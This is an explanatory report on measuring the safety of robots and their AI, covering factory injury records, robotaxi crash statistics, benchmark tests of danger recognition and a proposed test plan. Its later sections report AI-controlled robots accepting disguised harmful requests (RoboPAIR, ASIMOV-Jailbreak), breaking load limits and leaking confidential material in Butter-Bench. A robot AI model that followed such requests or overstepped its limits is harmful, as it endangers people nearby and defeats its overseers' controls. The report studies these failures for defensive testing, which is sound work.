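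The events and the exposure must also come from the same robots in the same places and years. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides autonomous-car incidents from several jurisdictions by 23.4 million miles driven in California alone. The result, 1.67 incidents per million miles, is close to the roughly 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers, but the incident database also includes near misses and software faults that no human driver would report to the police. The paper warns against relying on the comparison.

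### Deaths and injuries around factory robots

The longest record is *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023). Layne searched the descriptions in a national census of work deaths for terms such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", then read each case. He found 41 deaths in 26 years, of which 34 involved robots fixed in place and seven involved mobile ones. In 32 cases the robot struck or crushed the person while moving under its own power.

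Most of the deaths happened outside routine production, at least 24 of them during maintenance. Where the task was recorded, it was usually clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. In one case, a worker entered a die-casting cell without shutting off the power. In another, a worker was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it started up again. Fences protect people well during normal production, so the danger is concentrated in the short periods when someone is inside the fence with a machine that can still move. A humanoid robot in a home has no fence, and customers will want to free it when it gets stuck, for example on a rug.

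Layne counted 19 deaths in the first half of the period and 22 in the second, while the number of robots grew several times over, so the rate per robot probably fell. On the rough assumption that American factories had an average of 100,000 to 200,000 robots over those years, there was one death for every 60,000 to 130,000 robot-years. At that rate, the example fleet would kill someone about once a decade.

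Layne's count is probably too low. The injury codes had no separate entry for robots, so he could find only the cases whose description used one of his search terms. His employer, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), had earlier identified at least 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015, according to EHS Today. That is about 50% more deaths than Layne found, in a period two years shorter, and it would raise the rate to as much as one in 40,000.

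*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) found 77 nonfatal robot accidents from 2015 to 2022 in OSHA's severe-injury reports. Fixed robots caused 54 of them, mostly amputating fingers or breaking bones in the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, mostly breaking legs and feet. A humanoid has powerful hands and a heavy moving body, so it could plausibly cause both kinds of injury.

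Seventy-seven accidents in eight years is about ten a year, or only five for each death in the later years of Layne's data. This ratio looks too low. The accident reports cover only employers under federal OSHA, while many states run their own systems, and the brief description in a report may not mention a robot. The true number of serious injuries could easily be several times higher.

Insurance claims also cover minor injuries, such as cuts and bruises. For *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) found 2,399 claims that matched their search terms. Three reviewers read each claim and identified 1,076 that involved a robot. In 85% of these, the worker needed only medical care and missed no more than a week of work. Another 159 workers were away for longer. Six of them were left permanently unable to work, and one died.

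Those six claims account for almost half of the $8.3 million total cost, while the median claim cost $532. The average severity in a harm estimate therefore depends heavily on a few severe cases, and a small fleet may go years without one. Moving robots didn't cause all the claims. About a fifth came from overexertion, such as lifting robot parts, and 202 involved a robot with no power.

Annual claims in Ohio fell by 51% over the two decades. Suresh and colleagues suggest that new safety standards helped, which is plausible, but Ohio's manufacturing workforce also shrank, which alone would reduce claims. They couldn't calculate a rate because they had no reliable employee numbers. They classed three-quarters of the claims as "collaborative" work with a robot, but that category includes ordinary welding and material handling, so the figure doesn't show that arms designed to work beside people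 cause most injuries.

South Korea recorded 369 accidents that injured robot operators between 2009 and 2019, or about 34 a year, according to *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*. South Korea is one of the most automated countries in the world, yet Ohio alone had 54 claims a year. The two systems must count different things, so we can learn little about which workplaces are safer by comparing their totals.

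### Injuries that robots prevent

Robots also take over work that hurts people, and an estimate that leaves this out will make a useful fleet look worse than it is. In *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health*, Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2022) compared American commuting zones, the areas within which people travel to work. They estimated the number of robots in each zone from its 1990 mix of industries and the number of robots each industry later adopted. Using the 1990 mix reduces the bias that would arise if factories bought robots because of their own accident records.

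Brookings' *Keeping workers safe in the automation revolution* reports that from 2005 to 2011, an extra 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers was associated with about 1.2 fewer injuries a year per 100 full-time workers. An earlier version by Gihleb and colleagues put the reduction at about 16% overall and 28% in manufacturing.

Taken literally, the estimate that 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers prevent 12 injuries a year means that each robot prevents about nine, which is hard to believe. The injury records come from individual workplaces, which may have had many more robots than the average for their zone, and heavily automated areas may have lost their most dangerous jobs for other reasons. Even so, the benefit could be a hundred times smaller than the estimate and still outweigh the injuries robots cause, because the insurer in the Ohio study covers about two-thirds of the state's workers and received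 only 54 robot claims a year across thousands of robots.

European data show a similar pattern, with exceptions. De Simone, Guarascio and Reljic compared industries across the EU from 2011 to 2019 and found that growing robot use was associated with a 4.3% lower death rate and a 3.2% lower injury rate. Their summary for the International Federation of Robotics, *Do robots save lives and prevent workplace injuries?*, reports no benefit in low-tech manufacturing, where most injuries happen, or in countries where works councils have only a right to be consulted. The federation has an interest in good news, but the three researchers are academics, and these exceptions don't reflect well on its members.

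The main evidence that robots increase injuries comes from warehouses. The Center for Investigative Reporting examined 150 Amazon warehouses over four years and estimated that those with robots had 50% more injuries, according to Brookings. Amazon may have installed robots first where the work was already most dangerous, so the comparison doesn't show that the robots caused the extra injuries. Gihleb and colleagues also found more deaths from drugs and alcohol in areas of the United States with more robots, which an accident count would not include.

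The benefit of a humanoid fleet depends on the robots' job. A robot that lifts patients could spare nurses many back injuries, but most humanoids so far do work that prevents no injuries, such as dancing in shopping centres.

### Robotaxis compared with human drivers

Robotaxis have the best accident data of any robots that operate among the public. American companies have had to report their crashes to the federal road-safety regulator since 2021, and Waymo also publishes its mileage. Its latest comparison covers 271 million miles without a driver in five areas up to the end of June 2026, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). Waymo calculates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with serious injuries. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises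 an early study of 7.1 million miles that found a similar reduction of 80% in crashes with injuries.

Waymo gets these figures by dividing the crashes of its driverless cars by their miles and comparing the result with human crash rates on surface streets, which exclude motorways. Its charts include 95% confidence intervals, which show how far chance could have moved the result. These matter most for rare events. Waymo lists 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, or 87 fewer, which implies that human drivers would have had about 94 and Waymo had about seven. If we treat the human rate as exact, chance variation in a count of seven puts the true reduction somewhere between 85% and 97%.

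Estimates of serious injuries in a single city are far less certain. In Phoenix, Waymo's cars had 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, against 0.10 for human drivers, according to the Arizona news report *Data*. Over 68.6 million miles, that is about one crash, compared with seven expected for human drivers. A single crash can't rule out a long-run average of more than five over the same distance, so from the Phoenix figures alone, the true reduction could be only a fifth.

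The best outside check on Waymo comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. IIHS researchers reviewed 736 crashes involving automated cars from 2021 to 2024 and judged that a human driver would probably have reported 22% of them to the police, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of these reportable crashes in about 50 million miles. Their rate was 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same cities, according to Jacobs in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. That is a 68% reduction, though with chance variation in the 64 crashes alone, it could be anywhere from 60% to 76%. The researchers also adjusted for crashes that human drivers never report to the police, which they estimate at about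 half of all crashes.

Applying several definitions of severity to the same company shows how much the definition matters. Infobae reports 797 Waymo crashes in six months under the federal order, which counts any physical contact with a vehicle, person or property. Waymo's cars drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, based on the total of 170.7 million at the end of 2025 given in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). If the 797 crashes come from that half-year, the rate is about 8 per million miles.

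| What counts as a crash | Waymo crashes per million miles |
|---|---|
| Any physical contact, all cities | about 8 |
| Serious enough for a police report, 2021–2024 | 1.28 |
| Any injury, Phoenix | 0.58 |
| Serious injury or death, Phoenix | 0.01 |

The rows cover different places and years, but most of the 800-fold gap comes from their different definitions, so a critic who quotes the first row and a company that quotes the last can both be accurate.

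Critics mainly object to the comparison group. The average human driver includes people who are drunk, tired or on the phone, and many drive old cars without automatic braking. Infobae cites critics who say the results mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles tested part of this objection by also comparing Waymo with recent cars that have modern driver assistance. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing*, Waymo still had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for bodily injury. Both reductions were only two percentage points smaller than in the comparison with all drivers. New equipment therefore explains little of the gap, though a sober, attentive driver in a new car would be a harder standard.

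Differences in roads also make the comparison uncertain. Jacobs notes that half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on streets with speed limits below 25 mph, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Crashes on slower streets are milder, which would make Waymo's injury figures look better. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, but only 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. A robotaxi also has no passenger to injure when it drives empty between fares, but this can't explain why it hits fewer pedestrians.

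According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that overall totals can be used as publicity and to play down odd failures and traffic jams. His objection is reasonable, because a fleet with a low average accident rate can still fail in new ways that no human driver would. But Waymo's own data, the insurance claims and the IIHS study all show a large reduction in ordinary injuries, and only an unlikely combination of errors could account for the whole reduction.

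### Humanoids have clips instead of records

The public evidence on humanoids consists of videos. In June 2026, a humanoid kicked a child at a show in China. On 7 September, another kicked the remote control away from an engineer in Shaoxing, China. A clip of a shop robot in Saratov, Russia, circulated the same month.

As with other robot videos, viewers usually can't tell whether a trained model, a fixed routine or a remote operator produced the movement. If a kick was part of a fixed routine, the robot could have moved exactly as the programmer intended while a child was standing in the wrong place, and the remedy would be a barrier, not better software. Viewers also can't judge an injury from a few seconds of film, or tell whether the maker, the owner or the event organiser was at fault just by recognising the robot model. For a safety engineer, the Shaoxing case would be the most worrying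 if the remote control was also used to stop the robot.

Video clips help identify what can go wrong with robots, but they can't show how often it happens. Counterpoint's shipment figures imply roughly 25,000 robot-years in the first nine months of 2026, if every robot went to work on arrival. Three clips would then mean one incident per 8,000 robot-years. But many of those robots sat in laboratories or warehouses, so the true exposure was smaller. The number of incidents is even less certain. People share videos of a spectacular kick at a public show, but rarely of a fall in a customer's hallway or an accident in a company's test hall. The claim that a Figure robot punched a refrigerator, for example, became public only because a former employee sued. Clips also spread more widely as interest grows, so their number can rise even while the robots get safer.

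### What a year without injuries proves

Suppose the example company's robots accumulate 10,000 robot-years in its first year with no serious injuries. The observed injury rate is zero, but the true rate could still be well above zero, and a short calculation shows how high it could be.

If each robot has a chance r of seriously injuring someone in a year, and the robots fail independently, the chance that all N robots get through the year without an injury is (1 − r)^N, which is close to e^(−r × N) when r is small. Statisticians usually ask which value of r would make such a clean year happen only 5% of the time. That requires r × N to equal the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3. So

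highest plausible rate = 3 ÷ number of robot-years without an event

By this method, called the rule of three, 10,000 robot-years without a serious injury give an upper limit of 3 serious injuries per 10,000 robot-years. At that rate, 500,000 robots, about the number that two research firms expect makers to ship in 2030 alone, would cause 150 serious injuries a year. This is an upper limit rather than a prediction, so the company can't rule out any number up to about 150.

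| Serious injuries in 10,000 robot-years | Highest plausible rate per 10,000 robot-years | Serious injuries a year with 500,000 robots |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | up to 150 |
| 1 | 4.7 | up to 240 |
| 3 | 7.8 | up to 390 |
| 10 | 17.0 | up to 850 |

To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the company would need 300,000 robot-years without a serious injury, which would take its fleet 30 years. If the company hears about only half of the serious injuries, the upper limit after a year with no reports rises to 6 in 10,000, or 300 injuries a year among 500,000 robots.

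The limit also applies only to robots that behave the way they did during the count. If the company installs new software every month, each version collects only about 830 robot-years, and a month without accidents supports a limit no lower than 36 per 10,000 robot-years. The company can carry over its older record only if it shows that the update didn't change how the robots move around people. The rule assumes that robots fail independently, so it doesn't cover a fault shared by many robots.

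By this standard, even Waymo hasn't driven enough miles to show directly that its death rate is lower than that of human drivers. About 40,000 people a year die on American roads over roughly 3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.3 per 100 million miles. With no deaths in 271 million miles, the highest plausible rate would still be 1.1 per 100 million, barely below the human average. Waymo's record includes at least one death, in September 2025, when a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and was hit by another driver, who fled. The case for fewer deaths therefore rests on the drop in serious injuries, which is good indirect evidence.

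### Moving from factories to homes

Toddlers and older people would live with household robots, but the accident records include no toddlers and few people aged 65 or over. Everyone who died in Layne's study was between 20 and 64, and only 10 of the 1,076 claims in Ohio came from workers aged 65 or over. The workers in these records also had some training, and most of the robots were bolted down.

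A better estimate for homes splits the rate into parts:

serious injuries per robot-year = hours within reach of a person × falls per hour × chance that a fall seriously injures someone

The numbers below are invented to show how the parts interact, and they cover only falls. Suppose the example robot falls once in every 2,000 hours it spends near people. About a healthy adult, assume one in 1,000 falls nearby causes a serious injury, because the adult usually steps aside. Near a small child or a frail person, one in 25 falls does.

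| Where the 10,000 robots work | Hours near people per robot-year | Falls near people per year | Serious injuries per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fenced factory cells, trained staff | 20 | 100 | 0.1 |
| Homes with healthy adults only | 1,460 | 7,300 | 7 |
| Homes where a tenth of those hours are near children or frail people | 1,460 | 7,300 | 36 |

The robots are identical in all three rows, yet the last row has about 360 times as many injuries as the first. Most of the increase comes from more hours of contact. In the last row, children and frail people account for a tenth of the contact but four-fifths of the injuries, so a company could prevent most of the injuries by stopping the robot from walking when these people are near.

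A clean factory record is weak evidence that robots will be safe in homes. Ten thousand robots in fenced cells spend only 200,000 hours a year near people. If nobody is hurt in a year, the rule of three still allows up to one serious injury per 67,000 hours. Ten thousand home robots would spend 14.6 million hours a year near people, so the factory record can't rule out about 220 serious injuries a year, before allowing for the added risk to children. Measuring exposure in robot-years would hide this difference, because both fleets have the same number of robots.

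### What gets reported, and what is missing

Several reporting systems would record part of the harm from a robot fleet. If a robot crushed a shop assistant's hand and the assistant was hospitalized, the injury would appear in OSHA's severe-injury reports, provided the shop is under federal OSHA, but the report might not include the word "robot". Layne says that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics was considering separate injury codes for robots, which would let researchers find such cases without keyword searches. Suresh and colleagues suggest that reports include the robot's model number.

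The federal order requires companies to report crashes but generally not how many miles they drive. Only Waymo volunteered its mileage, so the IIHS couldn't calculate a meaningful crash rate for any other company, although it had found 50 qualifying crashes by the former robotaxi company Cruise and 10 by its rival Zoox. David Harkey, the institute's president, said the present system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion, according to Infobae. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* works around the missing mileage by comparing the mix of crash types across all companies. This can show that a company has relatively few crashes at intersections, but not whether it crashes often. The order doesn't cover delivery robots on the pavement, because they aren't motor vehicles.

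Reporting requirements are weakest for robots in homes. American companies must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission about defects that could create a substantial hazard, and since December 2024 EU law has required manufacturers to report accidents caused by their consumer products. Neither rule requires companies to publish how many of their robots are in use or how long they spend near people, so these reports would also lack the exposure data needed to calculate an accident rate.

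A usable estimate requires data on how many hours each robot spends walking near people, what kind of place it works in, and whether children or frail people live there. Every fall and unplanned contact should also be recorded, with its severity rated on a fixed scale. Each record should include the software version and whether a trained model, a fixed routine or a remote operator was in control. The company already has most of this data because its robots record their own movements, but customers have good reason to object to a machine that logs who is in the room. Coarse totals, such as hours near a child per month, would be enough. Someone outside the company should be able to check the totals against hospital and insurance records, because the company benefits from a low accident count.

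Falls matter most in this list because they happen far more often than injuries. With the invented figures above, the home fleet would have about 140 falls near people in a week, enough to measure the fall rate to within about 17%. The company could notice a bad software update within days. It would still have to learn from experience how often a fall hurts someone, and that rate may change when the robots move to new kinds of homes.

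## Testing the AI that decides what the robot does

A robot can stay within every force and speed limit and still scald a child. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) gives the example of pouring from a kettle. The tilt and flow are the same whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. Chatbot developers have a simpler problem, because a request for bomb-making instructions is dangerous whoever makes it. George Pappas, a roboticist at the University of Pennsylvania, says in GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) that a robot has to recognise when a reasonable request becomes dangerous "because of what's in the room".

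### Four steps from camera to movement

Suppose someone asks the example robot to make tea while a toddler stands at the counter. The robot's AI has to get four steps right, and each can fail separately.

Perception identifies and locates objects in camera images. If steam fogs the lens, the software may not detect the child's hand next to the mug. Scene understanding works out how the objects affect one another. The robot may detect the hand but not recognise that the boiling water could burn it. Planning puts the actions in order, and a robot that has recognised the danger may still pour first and ask the child to step back afterwards. The motor command carries out each action. Even with a good plan, the wrist can tilt too quickly and spill water over the rim.

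Some systems partly separate planning from movement. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, uses one model to interpret the scene and plan, and a second to generate the movements, so engineers can read the plan before the robot moves. When a single network goes straight from image to movement, engineers have to infer from the robot's behaviour whether a failure came from interpreting the scene, planning or generating the movement.

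### The Cruise collision

The best-documented case of a bad decision by a driverless vehicle happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, as its software required after some kinds of collision, and dragged her about 6 metres at up to 7.7 mph.

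Cruise's lawyers hired the engineering firm Exponent to find out why, and published its analysis in January 2024. The car had lost track of the woman just before the impact and classified the crash as a side impact. A side camera showed her legs throughout, but the software did not identify them as a person. After a minor side impact, pulling over is sensible because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash. The plan therefore suited the situation the software had inferred, and the motors carried it out correctly. The car would have passed a test that checked only whether it pulled over after a collision.

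California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars so they would stay still after such a crash. Cruise later paid a penalty for leaving the dragging out of its first reports to the federal regulator. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

A humanoid could make the same mistake as Cruise's software, although that software was not a robot foundation model. For example, a rule that makes a robot kneel whenever it detects a fault is usually sensible, but it could injure a child who has crawled underneath the robot.

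### How often robots complete their tasks

The newest figures come from Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Google DeepMind released to selected partners in November 2026. It controlled Apptronik's humanoid robot, Apollo 2, on working production lines at two Mercedes-Benz factories. The robots took metal brackets out of bins and laid them in trays in the order each car needed. They succeeded 96% of the time, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba* (2026). If that figure counts single brackets, a robot that handles 500 in a shift would make about 20 errors. Kanishka Rao, a DeepMind director, said that closing the 4% gap would be difficult, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*.

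In the laboratory, DeepMind tried more than 200 tasks and reported success rates 30% to 100% higher than for earlier versions. These are relative gains, so a 100% improvement could take a robot from 45% to 90% or from 10% to 20%. The previous model, released in July, unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts but had trouble tying a rubbish bag, according to XYZ's *Google zaprezentował nowy model Gemini AI. Stworzony specjalnie dla robotów*. DeepMind had trained it specifically for every task in its demonstration video, as Engadget's *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'* points out, so the video shows little about how it would handle an unfamiliar kitchen.

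Robots also have to stop at the right moment. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that DeepMind's July planning model matched a video frame to the correct one of five task stages 57.4% of the time. It did much better at finding the moment of a key event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. A kettle pouring 50 ml a second would release nearly 50 ml of boiling water in that time.

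Task success and safety are different measurements. A robot that makes tea but leaves the gas on has completed its task and created a hazard, while one that freezes with an empty cup in its hand has failed without causing harm.

### Recognising danger

ASIMOV-2.0 is the most detailed public test of whether AI models recognise physical danger. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues built it from American hospital records of injuries (*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, 2025). An AI model turned the records into short scenarios, such as a three-year-old with one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth, and five people labelled each one.

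On 319 written scenarios, the three best models of September 2025 identified the likely injury 92.3% of the time on average. They were worse at judging whether a proposed robot action would raise or lower the risk, where the top score was 74%. On 287 generated video clips, accuracy was 27% lower than on text for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% lower for OpenAI's GPT-5, with a smaller drop for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini's estimates of the last moment at which a robot could prevent the injury were off by 0.75 seconds on average. The example robot takes about 1.2 seconds to fall, so an error of that size can use up most of the time available.

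The worst results came from a test of whether models stay within a robot's limits. The researchers gave each model a picture and a rule, such as a maximum load of 20 kg, then asked it to point to the objects the robot could handle. Across 164 such pairs, the models broke the rule in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Training a robotics model on 200 extra examples brought its violation rate below that of every major model, which suggests that developers can fix much of this with little extra training data once they know what to test.

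All these models are now more than a year old, and Jindal and colleagues work for Google, one of the companies whose models were tested. Hansen and Xu report that the July 2026 planning model had improved at following safety rules and detecting people, and that it stopped a humanoid when someone came near. According to Infobae, DeepMind also says that Gemini Robotics 2.5 safely completed 33% more tasks than before with obstacles nearby and 43% more with people nearby. Nobody outside the company has checked these figures, and without the starting rates they don't show how many tasks still end unsafely.

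### What safety instructions cost

A developer can tell the model to be careful. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this helps. AI models chose a robot's actions one at a time in a physics simulator, across 161 household tasks with 388 hazards. Some hazards appear only as the robot works, such as a stained plate inside a closed cupboard. The simulator checks each safety condition at the right moment, so a robot fails if it puts an apple on the dirty plate and wipes the plate only afterwards.

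The researchers first gave the models a general reminder to consider hazards, then told them to list the hazards and plan around them before acting. Across all the models, the second instruction raised the share of safety conditions met by 9.3 percentage points and lowered task success by 9.4.

| Model | Tasks finished, general reminder | Finished safely | Tasks finished, hazards listed first | Finished safely |
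|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 33.8% | 53.8% | 33.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.3% | 38.8% | 56.3% | 33.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.5% | 33.8% | 67.5% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.8% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 52.5% |

Lu and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between safety and task completion, but GPT-4o still finished the same share of tasks safely. Its net drop of 27.5 points came entirely from tasks it would otherwise have finished unsafely. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished slightly fewer tasks overall, but the share it finished safely rose by 10 points. Only Claude finished fewer tasks safely, and most of its lost completions were still unsafe ones. Caution therefore reduces safe completions less than the overall drop in completed tasks suggests, although an abandoned task can leave its own hazard, such as a pan on a lit stove.

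When told exactly which hazards to avoid, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro met over 90% of the safety conditions. Their main weakness was noticing danger without help. These models are now out of date. The simulator contains no people moving about, so the results probably understate the difficulty of a real home.

### When a user asks for harm

In 2024, a team led by Alexander Robey reported that its RoboPAIR method got three robot systems to accept harmful instructions. In many of the tests, it succeeded on every attempt. Developers have since replaced the language models those systems used, but in November 2025, researchers from King's College London and Carnegie Mellon University still judged robots run by popular AI models unsafe for general use, according to The Robot Report's *Popular AI models aren’t ready to safely run robots, say CMU researchers* (2025).

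More recent tests show clearer progress against openly violent requests than against everyday hazards. Robocurve, a company that evaluates AI in physical settings, found that robots crossed its risk threshold in 27% of tests, as reported in Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii*. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash refused to stab a baby doll, but it put a can on a lit hob and a tool in a toaster, according to the Iranian news agency Mehr. When the testers blurred the camera images, the overall rate rose to 88%. A robot's ability to refuse depends on recognising what is in the picture, and kitchen grease could blur a lens without an attacker.

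With Gemini Robotics 2.5, DeepMind released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a public set of disguised harmful requests. Infobae reports that the current system, supervised by Google's Gemini 4 Argon model, resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for the July planning model. UA.News, citing Ars Technica, reports 1,500 requests and results of 98.8% and 73.5%. The reports may describe different subsets or scoring rules. Both show a large improvement but rely on Google's own measurements.

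Even the better figure leaves room for someone who keeps trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If the AI fails to refuse 0.5% of harmful requests, someone who makes a hundred attempts has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. At a failure rate of 1.2%, the chance is 70%. These figures assume that attempts are independent, but real attempts aren't, and someone who learns from each refusal would probably do better. A company can reduce the danger by making the robot stop and alert a supervisor after a few refused requests. This measure works only while the safeguards are running and doesn't protect against someone who takes control of the robot.

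### Whether chatbot safeguards carry over

The founders of the Physical AI Safety Institute, a new organisation that plans to train researchers in this field, argue that safeguards for chatbots won't transfer reliably to robots. Developers use huge numbers of written examples to train chatbots to refuse, and even then the refusals are less dependable in unusual situations. Robots meet unusual situations constantly, and collecting examples with real machines is slow and expensive. Further training on movements may also weaken what the original model learned about refusing. And a text filter can't check a network's output when that output is a stream of joint positions.

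The founders support this with *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock et al., 2025), which tested language models as the controllers of a small wheeled robot. Claude used the robot's camera to photograph confidential material and gave the picture to a user, although the same model refuses to reveal a user's secrets in text. The founders conclude that its training produced a shallow restriction tied to chat. But the model may instead have failed to recognise that the material was confidential, which would be a perception error. One demonstration can't show which explanation is right, and either would be a problem for a robot that works in homes.

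Robocurve's results suggest that chatbot safeguards partly carry over to robots. The AI still refused to stab the doll when it controlled a robot, and in that test the words and the picture made the harmful intent obvious. The safeguards didn't stop the task with the can on the hob because the danger came from a combination of ordinary objects. These results fit Pappas's distinction better than the claim that chatbot training is useless in a robot.

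The institute's founders worry about a robot that does very well in evaluations and then causes harm in a situation nobody tested. They accept much of the opposing view, which is that the market will solve the problem because nobody will buy a robot that drops plates or bumps into pets. They note that published success rates are typically 80% to 90% in controlled tests, and they expect developers to fix ordinary failures because the robots won't sell otherwise.

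Buyers can punish only the failures they notice. In IS-Bench, GPT-4o broke a safety rule but still finished the task in 47.5% of cases, and a customer who came home to a cooked meal might count many of those as successes. Serious injuries are too rare for one household to judge its robot's safety by them. In the invented example of homes with some children and frail people, 10,000 robots seriously injured 36 people a year. That is about one injury for every 280 robot-years, so nearly every customer would own a robot that had never seriously injured anyone.

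Commercial pressure will probably make robots competent, but it can't be relied on to remove rare or hidden dangers. The strongest evidence that it can make them safe is Cruise, which didn't survive the consequences of one badly handled collision. But Cruise needed a state permit, the crash happened on a public street, and investigators had detailed recordings. A household robot may need no comparable permit, and its owner may be the only witness to an accident.

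### Safeguards outside the model

Barez argues that a robot's safety shouldn't depend on its AI being right. Engineers can put a separate computer between the AI and the motors, with simple software and preferably its own sensors. This independent safety layer checks every command against fixed limits on speed, force and position. If a command would exceed a limit, the layer slows the movement or blocks the command.

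A zone limit shows how this works. Suppose a robot's hand must not enter a space around a person's face. To stop in time, its speed v has to satisfy

v × t + v² ÷ (2 × a) ≤ d

where d is the distance to the edge of the zone, t is the layer's reaction time and a is the braking deceleration. With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and braking at 5 m/s², the hand may approach at 1.8 m/s from half a metre away but only 0.6 m/s from 10 cm. If the person may lean forward, the layer has to subtract that movement from the distance.

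Engineers can test such a layer far more thoroughly than a neural network because it does so little. ISO 13849, a standard for safety controls on machinery, defines a level, often used for industrial robots, at which a control fails dangerously less than once in a million hours. The example fleet spends 14.6 million hours a year near people, so even this level allows up to about 15 such failures a year. Most would harm no one, because the AI would also have to issue a dangerous command before the fault was found. By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that the ability of the company's models to stop when people approach is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

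The layer can't catch harm that takes little force or speed, such as a robot handing over the wrong pills or leaving the gas on. Engineers can extend it with simple sensors and rules, such as a thermometer in the palm and a ban on bringing anything above 50 °C within a metre of a person. However, a robot that helps someone out of bed has to come that close. Barez also wants a physical emergency brake, though a walking humanoid falls if the brake cuts its power.

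Rule-checking can catch errors that a force sensor would miss, such as a stove left on. Before the robot moves, a program compares the planned steps with written rules, such as "after turning on the stove, turn it off". Programmers often write these rules in temporal logic, a notation for what must happen before, after or until something else. But a rule about children doesn't help if the cameras miss the child, and a robot that turns images directly into movement may produce no plan to check. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of the field, also describes monitors that use a model's internal signals to predict that a movement is about to fail.

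Some developers write the rules in ordinary language and have another AI model apply them. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes rules generated partly from hospital injury reports. The best version reached an alignment rate of 84.3% on the first ASIMOV test, so roughly one judgment in six was wrong. Such a model is useful as an extra check but too unreliable to be the only one.

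Human approval works best for rare, slow decisions, such as whether to give someone medicine. A person can notice context that the model missed, but can't react within the second it takes to spill a pan. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a test of whether the planning model asks for help when it is unsure. If each of the 10,000 example robots asks for approval ten times a day and each answer takes 15 seconds, the company needs about 52 people working eight-hour shifts. Because they will approve almost everything, they may stop looking carefully. The approver also must not be the person making the request, because a user who wants to cause harm could approve their own request.

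Combining these safeguards multiplies the protection only if they fail for different reasons. If the AI misses one danger in 100 and an independent check misses one in 100 of those, one in 10,000 gets through. If both use the same blurred camera image, close to one in 100 may still get through. A second AI model from the same developer, using the same cameras, therefore adds less protection than its test score suggests.

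### A test plan for the example fleet

The following plan is for the company with 10,000 humanoids. A regulator or insurer could choose different numbers, but the ones here show how much evidence a given claim needs.

Testers first choose 50 tasks that customers often request, such as making tea, clearing a table or restocking a shelf. For each task they build 20 dangerous scenes and 10 safe ones. They keep the command the same but change who is present, which objects are within reach, the lighting and the state of the camera lens. They use child-sized dummies with sensors instead of people, warm dyed water instead of boiling water, and foam instead of knife blades. The robot attempts every scene three times, for a total of 3,000 dangerous trials and 1,500 safe ones.

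*From bits to atoms* (2026), another survey of robot AI safety, includes a scale for scoring the results. Level S5 covers death, severe injury and comparably irreversible harm. S4 includes lesser injuries, damage and any breach of the robot's safety limits. In this test, the testers count an S4 event only if it endangers a person. They score each result by what would have happened with a real person and a real kettle.

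| Test | Trials | Pass mark | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous scenes, independent layer off | 3,000 | no S5 event, at most 10 S4 events | S5 below 1 in 1,000 and S4 below 1 in 170 |
| Safe scenes | 1,500 | at least 95% of tasks completed | the robot isn't passing by refusing to work |
| Harmful requests the company has never seen | 3,000 | no S5 event | S5 below 1 in 1,000 attempts |
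| Independent layer, given deliberately bad commands | 300 each for speed, force and zones | no limit exceeded | fewer than 1 in 100 missed for each limit |

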